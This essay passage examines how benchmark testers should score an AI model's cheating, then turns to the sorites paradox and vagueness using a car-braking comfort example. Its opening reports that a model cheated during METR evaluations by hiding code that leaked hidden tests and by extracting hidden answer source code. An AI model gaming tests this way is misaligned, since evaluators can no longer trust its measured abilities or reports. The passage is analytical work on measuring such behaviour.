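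In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment or use of methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

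| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The usual statistical uncertainty is much smaller. In a January note, METR (2026) estimates it at about a factor of two in each direction historically, and more for recent models.

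The estimated limit can depend heavily on how the tester treats cheating. Suppose a model honestly completes tasks of 4 and 8 hours and cheats on tasks of 16 and 30 hours. If cheating counts as failure, the limit lies between 8 and 16 hours. If it counts as success, the model has no failed task to set an upper bound, so any estimate above 30 hours comes only from the fitted curve. If the tester discards the cheating runs, there is no evidence above 8 hours. METR had a similar problem when it discarded real cheating runs, which left several of its most informative long tasks with no data.

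If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do, discarding the runs where it cheated removes failures and makes the horizon too long. Discarding them would be harmless if cheating had nothing to do with difficulty. The other two treatments don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do if it kept to the rules either. Counting cheating as failure measures how often it finishes by permitted means when it is free to try others, and counting cheating as success measures how often it gets the expected result by any means. A run that ended in cheating therefore has no verdict on whether the model could have done the task honestly.

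For the car touching the obstacle, the boundary stays between 40.3 and 40.6 km/h however someone settles the inconclusive runs, but a fitted curve does not guarantee that the honest horizon lies between 11.3 and 270 hours. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) observes that the curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks. Failures on those tasks make the curve shallower, which tends to raise the 50 per cent horizon, so changing such a failure to a success can lower it.

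The March note also says that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. So both 71 and 270 hours are far outside the tested range. To enclose a horizon, METR would need a group of tasks with a pass rate clearly below one half, and it can't have one for a horizon of 71 hours without longer tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the protocol should include the prompts and instructions as well as the rule for counting.

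Restricting a benchmark to tasks with clear answers avoids some of these disputes but narrows what it measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. METR's November update instead includes more open-ended tasks, for which the verdict depends more on who gives it.

### The sorites paradox

Some criteria stay vague even when one judge has all the facts. Suppose the car brakes evenly and has 15 m to stop. From 10 km/h it slows at 0.26 m/s², which is comfortable. From 40 km/h it slows at 4.1 m/s², which is uncomfortable because it presses passengers into their seat belts. The two speeds are 300 steps of 0.1 km/h apart. The step from 30.0 to 30.1 km/h adds 0.015 m/s² to the deceleration, which no passenger would notice.

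By the chain theorem, at least one of the 300 steps changes the verdict. But no single step seems able to turn comfortable braking into uncomfortable braking. If none does, the verdict at 10 km/h also holds at 10.1, then at 10.2, and eventually at 40, so even the hard stop is comfortable.

This is the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC. One grain isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to make a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The line-drawing sorites, a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), has the same form as the chain theorem. If the first member of a series fits a description and some later member doesn't, then some member fits while the next doesn't. A tester accepts this as a proof, but many philosophers find the conclusion hard to believe for a word like "heap".

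Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, treat the puzzle as one about a system's responses, whether the system is a person or a machine. They show that three assumptions can't all be true:

- Supervenience: the same input always gets the same response.
- Tolerance: every input has some surrounding set of close inputs that all get the same response as it does.
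- Connectedness: chains of overlapping sets of close inputs link two inputs that get different responses.

The theory first appeared in *Sorites without vagueness I* (2010). It requires no measure of distance. Instead, each input has one or more "vicinities", sets of inputs that count as close to it in some sense. Two inputs are connected if, however one picks a vicinity for every input, a finite chain of the picked vicinities, each overlapping the next, leads from one to the other.

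If tolerance holds, we can pick for every input a vicinity in which all the labels agree. By connectedness, a chain of these vicinities links an input that passes to one that fails. Each vicinity in the chain shares an input with the next, so all of them have the same label, and the input that fails must also pass. This is a contradiction, so at least one input has no vicinity in which all the labels agree.

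This result covers both theorems that testers use. If the vicinities of a speed are all the intervals centred on it, an input without a uniform vicinity is a boundary point by definition, and the result becomes the enclosure theorem. If speed comes in tenths and each speed's only vicinity is itself and its neighbours, the result becomes the chain theorem. Closeness doesn't have to work in both directions, so a tester could count a text's shortened versions as close to it without counting the text as close to them.

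Supervenience fails if a judge calls the same ride comfortable on Monday and uncomfortable on Tuesday. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest that such a system has a fixed probability of each response, and that these probabilities take the place of the labels. Their example is a large rusty balance close to tipping. It is hard to believe that one extra atom could tip it, but easy to believe that the atom could slightly change the probability of tipping. Similarly, 62 per cent of passengers might find 30.0 km/h comfortable and 61.8 per cent might find 30.1 km/h comfortable. With a target rate of one half, there is again a pair of neighbouring speeds somewhere that get different verdicts, but this sharp boundary comes from the target the tester chose.

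### Continuous change

Someone could try to avoid the paradox by letting the size of a harmless step depend on the speed. If the limit were 30 km/h, the steps could shrink as they approached it and never reach it, even if there were infinitely many. Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan's *A topological sorites* (2010) gives a version for continuous change that rules this out. Suppose that every speed, including the limit itself, has a range of speeds around it with the same verdict. Let c be the highest speed such that the ride is comfortable at every speed below it. Speeds just below c are comfortable, so by tolerance c and the speeds just above it are too. This contradicts the choice of c as the highest, unless the ride is comfortable all the way to 40 km/h.

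Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that this argument can support the opposite conclusion, that paradoxes of this type cannot arise in a "cohesive environment". On a path in one piece, a verdict that changes cannot be tolerant everywhere, so the paradox's assumptions are never all true together. A tester would read the enclosure theorem the same way. This reading removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why tolerance seems so plausible for "comfortable".

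Logicians have also measured how strong the axioms behind such arguments must be. Dzhafarov (2016), in *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites*, compares two ways of stating the conflict between tolerance and connectedness. If one assumes tolerance and concludes that inputs with different labels aren't connected, a weak system of axioms called RCA₀ is enough. It guarantees only sets that a computer program could produce. If one assumes connectedness and concludes that tolerance fails somewhere, the general statement is equivalent to a stronger system, ACA₀, which also guarantees sets that no program can produce, such as the list of all programs that eventually stop. (The note's concluding paragraph swaps the two results, but its theorems are clear.)

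Weber and Colyvan's argument depends on a least upper bound, the speed c, whose existence in general also requires ACA₀. A variant that covers the range with small uniform stretches and selects finitely many of them needs axioms of intermediate strength. Bisection needs weaker axioms because it doesn't look for c. To find the first speed at which the verdict changes, a tester might have to check infinitely many lower speeds. Bisection only has to find some change, and it can compute the position of that change to as many decimal places as the tester wants.

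### What a sharp pair shows about a vague word

Suppose a passenger labels recorded rides, and bisection ends with "comfortable" at 30.0 km/h and "not comfortable" at 30.1 km/h. This shows a change in the passenger's answers between those speeds, but theories of vagueness differ on what it shows about comfort.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, believe that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know. On this view, the ride stops being comfortable at some particular step, but the passenger's answers may change at a different one. Williamson also holds that someone can know a ride is comfortable only if slightly faster rides are comfortable too. So even if the passenger's answers change at the right step, between 30.0 and 30.1 km/h, the answer at 30.0 is correct by luck. An epistemicist can therefore trust a bracket from 20 to 40 km/h more than one from 30.0 to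 30.1, because the passenger can know the right answer at both ends of the wide bracket but not at both ends of the narrow one. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov object that if responses are fixed, one can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the bracket, and if nobody could ever find it, there is no reason to call any boundary the correct one.

Supervaluationists compare all the acceptable ways of making a word precise. Each way gives a last comfortable speed, so on their view it is true that there is one. But that speed is not the same on all of them, so the pair at 30.0 and 30.1 reflects only one acceptable way of drawing the line. Likewise, each judge on the panel had a limit, but no limit was common to all the judges.

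A supervaluationist tester could give a third label to rides that are comfortable on some acceptable readings of "comfortable" and not on others. This replaces one boundary with two, and critics ask why these should be any sharper. The rubric settled this question for the car touching the obstacle, because a tester can check for contact and dents, but no rubric specifies which readings of "comfortable" are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty higher-order vagueness and notes that no finite number of divisions seems adequate.

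If truth comes in degrees, "comfortable" might be true to degree 0.620 at 30.0 km/h and 0.617 at 30.1. In Jan Łukasiewicz's system, a common one, the statement "if 30.0 is comfortable, so is 30.1" is then true to degree 1 − 0.620 + 0.617 = 0.997. All 300 such statements can be almost completely true, yet the small losses can add up until the degree falls from 1 to 0. The degree behaves like a continuous score, and a sharp pair appears only when a tester demands a yes or no and so applies a threshold. The main objection is that nobody has explained where the numbers should come from.

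Pass rates can't be read as degrees of truth, because the two follow different rules. If "comfortable" and "not comfortable" are both true to degree one half, Łukasiewicz's weaker form of "and" makes "comfortable and not comfortable" true to degree one half as well. But if a passenger must choose one of the two answers, the probability of giving both is zero, whatever the pass rate.

Weber, Colyvan and Priest go further and accept that borderline cases are contradictory, so that a ride can be both comfortable and not comfortable. All the steps of the sorites can then be true without leading to the absurd conclusion. Beall (2011), in *Finding tolerance without gluts*, agrees that this is a major advantage but argues that one can have it without contradictions. A tester can record the answers without taking sides. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine a person who may reply "yes", "no", "both" or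 "neither", and point out that she either gives a particular reply or doesn't. "Both" is then another label, with a boundary between the rides that get it and those that don't.

The order in which a judge sees the rides can also move the pair. The encyclopedia describes Diana Raffman's suggestion that a person going step by step through such a series changes outlook when they switch answers, and would then also give the new answer to some of the preceding cases. A passenger who sees the rides in order of increasing speed might switch to "not comfortable" at 32 km/h and then, as the speed comes back down, keep saying it until 28 km/h. In bisection, each ride depends on the previous answers, so this effect could influence the result. The tester can check for it by showing the final few rides to new judges in random order.

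An engineer writing a standard has to choose a number, and Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that an arbitrary choice is rational when nothing favours any particular number. Suppose the standard says that braking is comfortable up to 3 m/s². With 15 m to stop in, the speed limit is then 34.2 km/h. At 2.9 m/s² it would be 33.6 km/h, and a passenger who prefers 2.5 m/s² can work out that it should be 31.2 km/h.
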